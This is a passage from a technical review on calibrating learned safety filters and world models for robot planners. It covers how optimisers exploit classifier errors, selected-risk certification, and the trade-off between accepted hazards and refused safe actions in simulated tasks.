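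Agrawal and colleagues tested the loop, which they call Online World Modeling. They planned with gradients, executed the plans in a simulator, and trained the world model further on the results. The approach follows DAgger, a 2011 method that retrains a policy on its own rollouts after an expert has corrected them. The table gives the plans' success rates.

| Task | Gradient planning, original model | After the retraining loop | After adversarial training | Cross-entropy method, original model |
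|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Reacher | 42% | Not tested | 76% | 66% |

The loop helped on only one of three tasks, and it did not close the gap between predicted and true distance. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that missing data was not necessarily the cause of the gap, and that the shape of the planning objective mattered more. The objective had many poor local minima as a function of the actions, and retraining the model left it about as rough as before. The study covers one kind of planner on tasks without safety constraints, but it shows that training on the planner's own plans can fail to stop exploitation even when a simulator supplies every true outcome.

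### Training against small changes

The method that worked in their tests, Adversarial World Modeling, needs no simulator and no new recordings. It alters the existing ones. For each recorded latent state z, action a and next state z′, the algorithm looks for small changes δ that make the prediction as wrong as possible, then trains the model to reduce

‖f(z + δ_z, a + δ_a) − z′‖².

A single gradient step approximates the changes, and fixed limits keep each coordinate of δ small. The training gave the planning objective fewer local minima and narrowed the gap between predicted and true distance. Gradient-based planning then took about a tenth as long as the cross-entropy method, while matching or beating it on five of six simulated tasks and coming within one point on the sixth.

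Agrawal and colleagues' main experiments measured progress towards a goal, not safety labels, and the result may not extend to safety labels. The algorithm changes the action but keeps the target z′ the same, so the model learns that slightly different actions have the same outcome. Near a hazard, that may be false. If one grip lifts a block cleanly and another a few millimetres away topples its neighbour, a smoother model could predict similar outcomes for both. A builder should check the false-safe rate close to known hazards before and after the training.

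### Asking which rollout looks real

Executing a dangerous plan to learn its outcome may be unacceptable. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes instead showing people two imagined rollouts and asking which is more physically realistic. The question should be about realism because a person asked which rollout does the task better might choose one in which the agent reaches the goal sooner by passing through a wall.

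Each answer trains the dynamics model directly. Let ℓ(σ) be the log-probability that the model gives to the transitions in rollout σ. The model's probability that a person prefers σ₁ to σ₂ is

1 / (1 + e^−(ℓ(σ₁) − ℓ(σ₂))).

Training raises this probability for the preferred rollout, which makes that rollout's transitions more likely under the model and the other rollout's less likely. RENEW starts more of the rollouts in states where the members of an ensemble disagree, so that fewer preference judgments cover transitions the model already predicts well.

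One comparison carries little information. In simple puzzle games, a model learning the dynamics from scratch needed about a million comparisons to reach an error comparable to that of learning from 1,000 recorded transitions, even though a program that knew the true dynamics answered every comparison correctly. Repairing an existing model took far fewer comparisons. With 1,600, RENEW raised the share of correctly predicted transitions in a small maze from 83.8% to 96.5%, while choosing the starting states at random raised it to 89.7%. In the largest maze, RENEW raised the share from 87.9% to 94.9%.

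The main experiments measured prediction error and ensemble disagreement, but did not run a planner on the repaired models or test safety labels. RENEW also draws its actions at random, so it doesn't search specifically for plans that exploit the model's errors, and it is less likely to request feedback on errors that the whole ensemble shares. A builder could also show people the plans the planner chooses. Even then, people can correct only the errors they can see, and an imagined rollout in which a tilted opaque bottle spills nothing looks realistic.

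### When the loop keeps finding new errors

Retraining corrects the errors the planner found, but it can create others. In the earlier 300-plan example, the classifier wrongly accepts each of 60 unsafe plans with a probability of 2%, and the planner chooses an unsafe plan 70% of the time. Suppose each round of retraining corrects the label of the plan that failed and leaves every other label unchanged. Two rounds would then be enough to remove all the errors in 88% of scenes.

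Now suppose retraining corrects the failed plan but gives each of the other unsafe plans a new 2% chance of being wrongly accepted. The planner's risk in the next round is still 70%, and after 20 corrections it is 55%. A real network will probably fall between these cases, because correcting one plan also changes the network's output for others, for better or worse.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues saw this kind of damage in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. After 100,000 comparisons from randomly chosen starting states, the model's error was 14% higher than before the extra training, whereas with states chosen by RENEW it was 32% lower. In this stage, their method used the original data only for starting states, not for training. A builder who still has that data can mix it with the new examples, which should reduce forgetting. The test after each round should use new starting situations and a full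 search, because a planner that avoids its old mistakes may make new ones.

Each new error also takes more runs to find as retraining lowers the violation rate. At a violation rate of 1%, the builder has to execute about 100 chosen plans to find one more error, and at 0.1% about 1,000. Early rounds need fewer runs, but a larger share of them are dangerous. In the 300-plan example, seven of the first ten plans would be unsafe on average.

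Testing plans in a simulator removes the danger, but the results show only what happens in the simulator, and the planner may learn to exploit differences between the simulator and the real robot. Stand-ins for hazards, such as foam obstacles, allow tests on real hardware. They may look different from the real hazards, so the builder also has to check that the classifier hasn't just learned to recognise foam.

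## Calibrating the threshold for the plans a planner chooses

An engineer with 499 logged hazards can set a filter's threshold so that it accepts at most 2% of new hazards of the same kind. But this limit no longer holds for the plans the robot executes if a planner searches for the most rewarding plan that the filter accepts. In the 300-plan example, each of the 60 unsafe shortcuts has only a 2% chance of passing, yet the planner executes an unsafe plan 70% of the time.

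The guarantee fails because selection breaks exchangeability, so the hazards that the planner executes are not a random draw from the log. About 2% of the logged hazards score below the danger threshold, but all of the unsafe plans that the planner executes do, because it executes only plans that score below the threshold.

An average error rate can also hide frequent errors on a class of hazards that the planner tends to choose. Suppose 1.5% of the logged hazards involve glass doors, and the filter accepts all of these but only 0.5% of the others. Its overall error rate is just under 2%, so it meets the target. But if the shortest route goes through a glass door, the planner will take it every time. An engineer who suspects glass doors can calibrate on them separately and use the strictest threshold that any class requires, but this works only for classes that somebody has thought of.

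### Covering all 60 unsafe plans

One response is to require a much lower error rate for each hazard. The chance that the filter accepts at least one of 60 hazards is no greater than the sum of the 60 individual chances. This is called a *union bound*, and it holds whether or not the errors are independent. Keeping each hazard's chance at or below 0.01/60, or about 0.017%, is therefore enough to keep the overall chance at or below 1%.

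For an error level of δ, the calibration rule requires δ(n + 1) to be at least 1, so the engineer needs n = 5,999 held-out hazards. The threshold is then the lowest danger score among them. If the 60 new hazards are independent draws from the same source, any of them can pass only if one of them has the lowest of all 6,059 scores. The probability of that is 60/6,059, or 0.99%, so the union bound is almost exact here. If the errors are correlated, the threshold is stricter than it needs to be.

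A threshold that depends on a single example is also fragile. If someone mislabels one very safe action as a hazard, its low danger score becomes the threshold and the filter refuses almost everything. Using the tenth-lowest score would avoid this but requires 59,999 hazards. Larger searches also require more hazards. Even with the lowest score as the threshold, a search over 1,000 candidates, 200 of them unsafe, requires about 20,000.

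### When the planner samples again

The union bound still requires each of the 60 plans, taken alone, to be exchangeable with the held-out hazards. This is plausible if the planner generates all its candidates before the classifier scores any, and the hazards came from the same generator. The cross-entropy method breaks this condition in its second round, when it samples new plans near the best ones the classifier accepted.

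Suppose the classifier errs only on borderline hazards, such as paths that pass a person slightly too closely, and borderline hazards make up 0.5% of the held-out hazards. If its overall error rate is 0.017%, it accepts 3.3% of borderline hazards. The most rewarding plans from the first round probably pass people as closely as the classifier allows, so most of the unsafe candidates in the next round may be borderline. If there are 60 borderline candidates and errors are independent, the classifier has an 87% chance of accepting at least one, compared with the 1% implied by the overall error rate.

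Counting every round in the union bound doesn't solve this. The engineer could collect 60,000 hazards to cover ten rounds, but the calculation would still be valid only if the hazards in round ten resembled the held-out ones.

### Good coverage in the wrong places

*Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem in constraint learning. A decision x is acceptable if h(x) ≤ 0, but calculating h requires a slow simulator. The optimiser therefore uses a learned estimate ĥ and minimises its objective over decisions with ĥ(x) + q ≤ 0. The conformal margin q is large enough to *cover* about 90% of random inputs, meaning that h(x) ≤ ĥ(x) + q for those inputs.

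They prove that this coverage puts no limit on how often the chosen decision is unacceptable. In their example, a decision is a pair of numbers u and v between 0 and 1. The true constraint is u + v ≤ 1, but the learned one ignores u and requires only v ≤ 1. A margin of 0.9 covers 90% of random inputs and tightens the learned constraint to v ≤ 0.1. Every objective favours a large v, so the optimiser always picks v = 0.1. If the objective also favours a large u, it picks u = 1, and the total of 1.1 breaks the true constraint. The violation rate is therefore the share of objectives that favour a large u, which could be anything from 0% to 100%. Raising the coverage to 99% lowers the total only to 1.01, which is still above the limit of 1.

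Engineers often correct for a mismatch between calibration and test data by giving more weight to the calibration examples that resemble the test data. Thind and colleagues prove that this correction cannot be used when the chosen decisions lie exactly on the boundary of the learned constraint, because random inputs almost never lie there and so no weighting of them can represent those decisions. A planner that samples its candidates will seldom land exactly on the boundary, so the proof doesn't rule out reweighting for it. Reweighting would still require knowing how much more often each kind of plan appears among the planner's choices than in the calibration data.

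They measured the effect in three simulated design problems: a methane reactor with a minimum output, a chemical plant with a minimum product flow, and a water network with a minimum pressure. For each problem, they ran 1,000 optimisations with different objectives.

| Problem | Random inputs covered by the margin | Violations without the margin | Violations with the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methane reactor | 89–94% | 48.8% | 48.5% |
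| Williams–Otto plant | 90–92% | 36.6% | 35.2% |
| Hanoi water network | 90–92% | 50.7% | 48.5% |

The margin gave the promised coverage for random inputs but almost no protection for the chosen decisions. A separate experiment on the reactor and the plant showed that the optimiser's choices caused this gap. In almost all of its 30 runs, the margin covered random points 12 to 70 percentage points more often than chosen decisions equally close to the boundary. In one run, it covered only 17% of the chosen decisions. Adding a penalty that pulled the optimiser towards a safe point raised coverage of the chosen decisions to 100% in 28 runs.

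Tightening the margin on the reactor by raising the target from 90% to 99% made one learned constraint cover its chosen decisions, but their objective values were 20% to 26% worse. A neural network with the 99% target still covered only 76% to 96% of its chosen decisions.

### Calibrating on the chosen plans

Thind and colleagues therefore calibrate on the decisions that the optimiser returns. They define the *selected risk* as the probability, over objectives drawn from a stated distribution, that the returned decision breaks the true constraint. A run that returns no decision counts as a violation. For a robot, the equivalent of an objective would be a starting situation together with a goal. Their procedure, selected-risk calibration, works as follows:

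1. Choose several shapes of margin, such as a constant one and one that grows with the model's estimated error. Using one set of objectives, scale each shape until it costs the same amount of objective value.
2. Run the optimiser on a second set of objectives, and keep the shape with the fewest violations.
3. Lock the margin. Run the optimiser on a third set, and check every returned decision against the true constraint.
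4. Calculate an upper confidence limit on the violation rate, and certify the margin if the limit is no higher than the target.

In their experiments, the target was a violation rate of at most 12%, and the third set had 300 objectives. They tested 40 margins and wanted at most a 5% chance of certifying any margin that missed the target, so they allowed each test an error probability of only 0.125% (5% divided by 40). A margin passed if it had at most 19 violations in 300, or 6.3%.

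By the theorem, with probability at least 95%, every certified margin has a selected risk of at most 12%. This result requires that the objectives in the third set be independent draws from the stated distribution and not be used to build the margin. It assumes nothing about the accuracy of the learned constraint or the size of the search, because each complete run counts as one trial that either breaks the constraint or does not.

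This can require far fewer examples than the union bound. By the calculation from the search-budget test, 299 runs of one locked planner without a violation show with 95% confidence that the selected risk is at most 1%. If one run breaks the constraint, the engineer needs 473 runs in total. These numbers are the same whether the planner compares 60 unsafe plans or 60,000, because only the chosen plan counts. The drawback is that someone has to find out what each chosen plan really does. An engineer who wants to test 20 thresholds on the same starting situations also has to divide the 5% allowed chance of error between them, which raises the requirement from 299 violation-free runs per threshold to 597.

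Thind and colleagues certified 28 of the 40 margins and checked 30 of the 40 on 200 new objectives each. Of those 30, the 22 certified margins had violation rates of 5% or less, and the eight rejected ones had rates between 13% and 20%. When they repeated the certification with new objectives, 39 of the 40 verdicts stayed the same.

The certificate is still an average over objectives drawn in equal numbers from five families, so a selected risk of 12% could mean a rate of 60% in one family and zero in the others. Certifying each family separately would take more runs. The certificate also applies only to the tested solver with the tested number of starting points. The experiments used problems with five to eight decision variables and did not involve robots, although the theorem covers any fixed procedure with checkable outcomes.

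### A guarantee that assumes selection away

*Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues, 2025) offers a guarantee for chosen decisions without checking any of them. Its method, C-MICL, puts a range around each prediction, wider where a second model predicts larger errors, and accepts a decision only if every outcome in the range is acceptable. The paper's theorem is that a decision that passes this test is truly acceptable with probability at least 1 − α.

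The theorem assumes that, once we know whether a decision is truly acceptable, passing the test gives no further information about whether its range contains the true outcome. But a decision passes only if every outcome in its range is acceptable, so if an unacceptable decision passes, its range must have missed the true outcome. The assumption can therefore hold only if no unacceptable decision ever passes, which is stronger than the theorem's conclusion.

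Without the assumption, Ovalle and colleagues have a weaker guarantee that a randomly drawn unacceptable decision passes with probability at most α, because in their theory they calibrate separately on acceptable and unacceptable examples. A threshold calibrated on logged hazards gives the same kind of guarantee, which does not cover decisions picked by an optimiser. They acknowledge that their assumption could fail if the accepted decisions are concentrated where the ranges are unreliable. They argue that some such assumption is unavoidable, because the calibration data help determine which decisions the optimiser can choose.

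In experiments on 100 versions of the methane reactor problem, C-MICL met its 90% target with all four types of learned model but worsened the objective value by about 7% on average. It also met the target on the food-basket problem.

Thind and colleagues found much higher violation rates when they compared C-MICL with a correction fitted to the errors at chosen decisions. The table shows these rates when every method gives up as much objective value as C-MICL does at its published setting. Some entries come from fewer than five repetitions.

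| Method | Methane reactor | Williams–Otto plant | Hanoi water network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction fitted at chosen decisions | 7% | 8% | 10% |
| C-MICL | 33% | 34% | 44% |
| C-MICL, error model retrained on the same extra data | 12% | 23% | 43% |
| Ensemble of five learned constraints | 27% | 20% | 7% |
| Larger constant margin | 26% | 20% | 22% |
| Each variable kept within a central range of its data | 28% | 26% | 20% |

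This test was harder than Ovalle and colleagues' own because two of the five families of objectives steered the optimiser towards inputs chosen partly for their large underestimates. The learned constraints were also different. But the 17% coverage came from a run with C-MICL's type of margin, a neural network, and objectives drawn the way Ovalle and colleagues drew theirs. On the water network, where the learned constraint was already very accurate, the ensemble led to fewer violations than the fitted correction. With only a quarter of the budget, the fitted correction still led to violations in 42% of the reactor runs, so it also needs certification.

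### Adjusting the threshold during use

Certification happens before deployment. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, instead adjust the threshold while the robot moves. Their filter is ACoFi, which missed the slippery patch in Cao and Bansal's test. It keeps a history of how much it has overestimated the safety of its actions and uses adaptive conformal inference to turn this history into an allowance q. The filter accepts the next action only if its predicted safety value is above

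q + γε + (1 − γ)ℓ,

where ℓ is the current margin, γ is the discount factor and ε is the lowest acceptable safety value. If the filter has missed too often, q becomes infinite and the fallback policy takes over.

The theorem limits the share of steps on which the next safety value falls below the bound the filter had calculated. For a target of 20%, with the settings from their car test and αₜ starting at the target, the limit is 37% over 100 steps and 22% over 1,000. The theorem doesn't require exchangeability, so it holds even if a planner chose the actions by exploiting errors. However, it concerns the *learned* safety value, so if the value function rates a hazard as safe, the robot can hit it without the filter recording a miss. The theorem also doesn't show that the fallback policy is safe and, like Cao and Bansal's, it doesn't limit when the misses occur.

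In a simulated driving task with 1,000-step runs, the learned safety value was negative on 287 steps per run without a filter, 140 with a fixed threshold and 36 with ACoFi at the 20% target. These counts use the same learned value as the filters, so they omit any hazards that the value misses. The car reached an average of 5.9 goals without a filter and 1.2 with either filter.

### Planning with room for error

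*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) builds the allowance for errors into the search. Its planner, SLS², chooses a path together with a feedback controller that corrects deviations from it. The planner calculates which latent states the robot could reach at each step if the predictions were wrong by as much as calibration allows. These states form a *tube* around the path, and the planner then tightens the safety constraint so that the whole tube should stay safe.

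Conformal calibration sets the largest prediction error to allow for, the classifier score a state needs to count as safe, and the size of an ellipsoid that contains most of the held-out latent states. The tube must stay inside the ellipsoid, which is a practical trust region because the latent states in the safety tests have only 10 or 24 dimensions.

To keep the total error level of a T-step plan at δ, the planner uses a union bound and calibrates the prediction error at δ/T per step. For 15 steps and a total of 10%, that is 0.67% per step, which requires at least 149 held-out transitions. The bound covers the steps of one plan, but not the many plans the optimiser considers.

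The theorem guarantees that the robot's latent states stay inside the tube for the whole plan with probability at least 1 − δ. It assumes that the prediction errors during execution are exchangeable with the held-out ones, and the planner's selection of plans can break this assumption. Nath and colleagues support the assumption by collecting calibration data from randomised rollouts with varied starts and goals. The ellipsoid also keeps the planner near familiar states but, like other trust regions, can admit false predictions.

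The theorem also does not account for the classifier's errors. Nath and colleagues calibrate the classifier's threshold on sampled images of violations, so the result holds for violations sampled the same way. A planner that chooses plans near the safety boundary could find a violation that the classifier accepts, even if the world model's predictions are all correct.

They tested the planner on three simulated tasks, with about 35 trials each. The table gives the share of trials without a violation.

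| Task | SLS² | Same planner without the tube | Latent safety filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-jointed arm with a limit on one joint | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Moving a cube with the gripper below 9 cm | 94% | 31% | 0% |
| Moving a rope around an obstacle | 100% | 69% | 37% |

The planner without the tube used the same classifier and ellipsoid, so the large differences on the last two tasks come from allowing for prediction errors. Even so, 35 independent trials without a violation show only with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 8%. Planning took 0.36 to 0.65 seconds per step, which is too slow for a robot arm that needs 15 decisions per second.

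### Wording a safety claim

These guarantees can all quote a number such as 90% or 95%, but the numbers describe different events.

| Guarantee | What the number describes | What it assumes about the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold calibrated on logged hazards | How often a new hazard from the same source passes | It does not select hazards that the filter underrates |
| Ovalle and colleagues | How often a decision that passes the learned test is acceptable | Its choices do not favour decisions with wrong prediction ranges |
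| Thind and colleagues | How often the chosen decision breaks the true constraint, with a stated confidence | It is the planner that was tested, with the same settings |
| Huriot and colleagues | The share of steps on which the learned safety value falls below its predicted bound | Nothing |
| Nath and colleagues | How often the robot stays inside the tube for a whole plan | Its choices do not make prediction errors larger than in the held-out data |

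"The filter accepts only 2% of hazards" is therefore not a claim about how safely a robot behaves. A defensible claim has to name the distribution of situations, the planner, its search budget and the error level. For example:

*In starting situations drawn at random from the March delivery log, planner version 4, with five rounds of 300 candidates and a safety threshold of 0.3, comes within 50 cm of a person in at most 1% of runs, with 95% confidence. The evidence is 299 independent runs with foam figures in place of people, none of which broke the rule.*

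The claim also has to mention the foam figures, since they are only stand-ins.

The claim weakens if the robot later meets different situations. Thind and colleagues show that the selected risk can rise by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of situations. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of situations. If 5% of future deliveries are in a new kind of building and the rest are as before, the limit on the selected risk rises from 1% to 6%.

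The engineer also needs new test runs after changing the world model, the search budget, the fallback policy or the threshold, even if the new threshold is stricter. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) calibrated five separately trained filters at the same strict error level. One of them had violations in 22% of runs and another in 2%, compared with 46% without a filter. The worse filter's threshold was so cautious that control kept switching to the fallback policy, which then ended up in unfamiliar states and sometimes acted unsafely. Tabbara and colleagues therefore added a second round of conformal calibration, which checks the finished system under the conditions its own actions produce.

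## What pessimism costs in refused safe actions

A filter that refuses every action accepts no hazards, but it also prevents the robot from finishing any task. Every form of pessimism described so far moves a system towards this extreme. A stricter threshold makes a filter accept fewer hazards but refuse more safe actions, until the robot can no longer finish its task. With UNISafe, for example, 8% of block-plucking runs were incomplete, compared with 1% without a filter.

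Planners face the same trade-off. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) shrinks the free space and the goal region to allow for prediction errors. Raising the required coverage from 30% to 90% increased the share of runs that completed the task from about 80% to 100%, but the planner found an acceptable plan less often.

How often a filter refuses safe actions also depends on what information it has. Kim and colleagues calibrated two filters for the opaque rice bottle, and each let 7 of 50 full bottles spill. When the bottle was empty, and therefore safe to pour from, the filter with only a colour camera refused 82% of pours, while the one that also had a touch sensor refused 40%.

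### Counting the refusals a latent state forces

An encoder can give a safe situation and a dangerous one the same latent state. A filter that receives only the latent state and the action can then refuse an action in the dangerous situation only by also refusing it in the safe one. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) constructs an extreme case in which the latent model makes no errors and every latent signal indicates safety while the physical state becomes arbitrarily unsafe. No monitor that relies on the encoder's output can detect this failure.

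In their later study of a filter's refusals, Mootz and colleagues use logged transitions to estimate how many safe actions are refused because of pessimism. Two images almost never produce exactly the same latent state, so the researchers group similar latent states and actions into *cells*. The *overlap* is the share of safe transitions that lie in a cell with at least one hazard.

A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts none of the logged hazards must refuse every cell that contains one, along with all the safe transitions in that cell. The overlap is therefore the lowest refusal rate such a filter can have, and a filter that refuses only those cells achieves it.

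Here is an invented example with 100 safe transitions and 20 hazards.

| Cell | Safe transitions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 20 | 9 |
| D | 10 | 10 |

Cells B, C and D contain hazards, so the overlap is 60%. Half of it comes from the single hazard in B. If the engineer tolerates missing one hazard in 20, the filter can accept B, and refusals fall to 30%. A better encoder could reduce refusals without missing any hazard. If it put B's hazard in a separate cell with only five of B's 30 safe transitions, the overlap would fall to 35%.

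The overlap depends on the size of the cells, ranging from 100% when all the transitions share one cell to zero when each has its own. It is therefore useful only for comparing latent states on the same data with the same number of cells. A trained classifier can also separate transitions within a cell, so it may refuse far fewer safe actions than the overlap suggests.

### Three ways to use the labels

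Mootz and colleagues compared three designs in a simulated U-shaped maze, where a planner steers a ball to a goal. Each episode has a block in a random place. The encoders receive two camera images and the ball's position and velocity, but only the images show the block. An action consists of five pushes, and if the filter refuses it, the ball brakes. The researchers count an action as a hazard if the ball hits a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards.

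The data were 3,000 episodes of 60 random actions, and about 17% of the actions were hazards. The designs differ in where the safety labels enter the training:

- **Planner latent:** the world model trains without safety labels, and a classifier then learns to predict them from its latent states.
- **Jointly trained latent:** the world model also learns to predict the safety labels, so the planner and the filter share a latent state that should reflect safety.
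- **Separate safety encoder:** the world model stays unchanged, and a second encoder trains only to predict safety.

The researchers trained the same kind of small classifier on each latent state. To calibrate it for a 2% error level, they took one hazard from each of 598 held-out episodes and set the threshold at the 11th-lowest danger score.

| Design | Overlap | Hazards accepted | Hazards caused by the block accepted | Safe actions refused |
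|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner latent | 96–97% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30% |
| Jointly trained latent | 94–96% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16% |

All three filters met the 2% target to within sampling error, but the one with the separate encoder refused about half as many safe actions as the others. It also had by far the lowest overlap.

Smaller differences in overlap are less informative about refusals. With twice as many latent cells, the jointly trained latent had a lower overlap than the planner latent (78–81% against 84–86%), yet its filter refused slightly more safe actions. Some refusals also come from the classifier rather than the encoder. The same classifier refused 26% of safe actions even when it had the full state of the maze, including the block's position, so missing information can't explain those refusals.

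### A 2% average that hides the block

The filter on the planner latent accepted 1.8% of all hazards but 15.3% of those caused by the block. The overall rate was much lower because the walls caused most of the hazards. The block caused at most about 12% of them, since accepting 15.3% of that share would already account for the full 1.8%. The glass doors in the previous section were an invented example of the same problem.

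To find the cause, Mootz and colleagues created 600 *scene pairs*. The scenes in each pair have the same ball position, velocity and action, but the block is in a different place, so the action is hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. On the planner latent, the filter refused both scenes in 484 pairs and accepted both in the other 116. The block was visible in the images, but the encoder had discarded it, and the latent states of the two scenes were almost identical.

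The filter on the jointly trained latent classified both scenes correctly in only 10% of pairs, compared with 86% for the filter on the separate encoder. Adding the labels to the world model's training helped very little here. But the researchers tested only one weight for the label loss and one training run, so a larger weight might have worked better.

A stricter threshold can't make the filter on the planner latent distinguish the two scenes in a pair. The filter would accept fewer block hazards only by also refusing more safe actions. A simple way to check an encoder for this problem is to build scene pairs by moving one object and keeping everything else the same, then see whether the danger score changes.

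### Refusals that stop the task

The researchers then ran the planner with each filter in 150 new episodes. The goal was reachable in 109 of them, and in the other 41 the block was in the way. An episode ended when the ball reached the goal or touched something, or after 60 actions. In the table, goals reached and stops are shares of the 109 episodes, while contacts are shares of all 150. The full-state filter, included for reference, uses the block's true position.

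| Filter | Goals reached | Stopped short | Wall contacts | Block contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| Full state | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |
| Planner latent | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| Jointly trained latent | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

Without a filter, 28% of the episodes with a reachable goal ended in a contact. With the separate encoder, 6% did, and the ball stopped short in 22%. The filter prevented most contacts without reducing the number of goals reached.

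In this test, the filter with the separate encoder used a different classifier, which had refused 19% of safe logged actions instead of 16%. The filter on the planner latent had refused 30%. The two filters differed by 11 percentage points in these refusals, but by 39 points in how often the ball stopped short. Repeated refusals may explain the larger gap, because the ball is at rest after braking and the planner may propose much the same push, which the filter refuses again.

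With the separate encoder's filter, the ball also touched a wall in 6% of episodes, the most of any filter. A ball that keeps moving has more chances to hit a wall, but if any contact is unacceptable, an engineer might still prefer a filter that stops the ball more often. The 6% doesn't contradict the 2% error level, which applies to each hazard, not to each episode. The calibration hazards also came from random actions, so the bound isn't guaranteed to hold for actions the planner chose. Both the bound and the ranking of the three designs still need tests beyond this one maze and one world model.

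### A refusal needs a safe fallback

Refusing an action protects the robot only if the fallback action is safe from its current state. Mootz and colleagues call a state recoverable if the backup policy, starting there, can avoid failure for a fixed number of steps and end in a state where it remains safe indefinitely. For the ball, that final state is standing still.

A backup action in a recoverable state provably always leads to another recoverable state, because the robot moves one step along a path that avoids failure and the extra step at the end stays within the safe set. The robot can therefore leave the recoverable states only if the filter accepts a hazard. The proof assumes a deterministic system, a fixed backup policy, and a robot that starts in a recoverable state. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) gives this last condition for safety filters in general.

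The researchers checked 2,500 braking sequences in the maze, and the ball always stopped without a later contact. But a sudden stop would be a poor fallback for a car on a motorway or a robot carrying a full glass. Learned fallbacks can also fail. Kim and colleagues' colour-only filter, for example, left the wax on the heat. With a stricter threshold, the fallback takes over more often, which made one of Tabbara and colleagues' filters less safe.

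A filter that rejects a policy's action can't always replace it with another of the policy's own actions. In *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, Bolla (2026) tested robot policies that turn images and instructions into arm movements, with a filter that used an exact copy of the simulator as its world model. When a policy's first choice was unsafe, all 64 candidates were also unsafe in 43% of cases on one benchmark and 44% on another.

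Bolla's filter could therefore also fall back on lifting the arm straight up or away from the nearest object. On LIBERO-10, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, the filter raised the share of episodes without a violation from 70.5% to 94%. Without the fallbacks, the gain was 9.5 percentage points smaller. Task success fell from 88% to 83% with the full filter, even though its predictions were exact.

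If no action passes, a system needs a plan for what to do next. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes trying these options in order:

1. Brake with a manoeuvre verified in advance.
2. Reverse to the last state that had an acceptable action.
3. Plan again with more candidates and a shorter horizon.
4. Ask a person to take over.

The third option enlarges the search, so the search-budget test should include it. The paper also recommends reporting a robot's collision rate together with how often it uses each option, since a robot that is safe only because it keeps stopping is not useful.

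### When the fallback causes the refusals

Some filters accept an action only if the robot could safely switch to a backup policy immediately afterwards. If the backup policy is limited, these filters can refuse actions even when the original plan is safe. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, simulated a robot in a hallway where an obstacle as wide as the hallway kept passing through at twice the robot's top speed. The backup policy drove the robot into a side pocket.

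One filter, model predictive shielding, checked whether the robot could take one 0.1-second step and then return safely to the pocket. It sent the robot back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached, so the robot never reached the goal. Another filter, gatekeeper, also checked whether the robot could continue for up to ten seconds before switching to the backup. With gatekeeper, the robot reached the goal and followed its original controller for 87.5% of steps, compared with 55.3% for model predictive shielding.

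These filters used known equations of motion. With a learned world model, gatekeeper would depend on longer and less reliable predictions. It also accepts an action if any of about 100 switching times passes the check, so one wrong label could cause it to accept an unsafe action.

### Choosing an error level

Mootz and colleagues measured how many safe actions each filter refused at seven error levels. The last two columns below, calculated from their results, show how many more safe actions the filter refuses for each additional hazard it stops, compared with the row above.

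| Error level | Refused, planner latent | Refused, separate encoder | Extra refusals per hazard stopped, planner latent | Extra refusals per hazard stopped, separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.1% | 4.4% | – | – |
| 10% | 10.5% | 7.2% | 3 | 1 |
| 5% | 19.5% | 11.4% | 9 | 4 |
| 2% | 30.2% | 16.1% | 18 | 8 |
| 1% | 40.2% | 20.5% | 50 | 22 |
| 0.5% | 55.5% | 24.7% | 152 | 42 |
| 0.2% | 66.8% | 28.0% | 187 | 54 |

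The calculation assumes that 168 of every 1,000 proposed actions are hazards, as in the logs, and that each filter accepts exactly the stated share of those hazards. Lowering that share from 2% to 1% for the separate encoder stops about 1.7 more hazards per 1,000 actions and refuses 37 more safe actions, or 22 for each additional hazard stopped. The jointly trained latent's refusal rates were within three percentage points of the planner latent's at every level.

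To choose a level, an engineer can decide how many refused safe actions would be as bad as one accepted hazard. If that number is 30, the filter should become stricter as long as stopping each extra hazard adds fewer than 30 refusals of safe actions. This rule gives a level of 1% with the separate encoder and 2% with the planner latent, so the better encoder makes a stricter filter worthwhile.

If a hazard could injure someone, the answer might be in the thousands, and even 0.2% would be too lenient. At 0.2%, the threshold is already the lowest danger score among the 598 calibration hazards, so a stricter level would require more calibration hazards.

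The answer also depends on how often the planner proposes hazards. If only 1% of its actions were hazards, moving from 2% to 1% with the separate encoder would add about 440 refusals per hazard stopped, instead of 22. An engineer should measure refusals on the planner's own proposals and count how often those refusals stop the task. The engineer should choose a level on development data, then set the threshold with fresh hazards.

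The best level of pessimism can also change with conditions. Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, tested two filters on a simulated race car. Both tracked the clearance the car would have during its best emergency manoeuvre. The strict filter let this clearance shrink by at most 8% per step, and the permissive one by at most 55%. With the tyre grip the filters assumed, the car completed 60 laps under each filter without crashing, and laps took 31.4 seconds under the strict filter, a second longer than under the permissive one. With less grip, the car crashed in 10 of 60 laps under the permissive filter and in none under the strict one.

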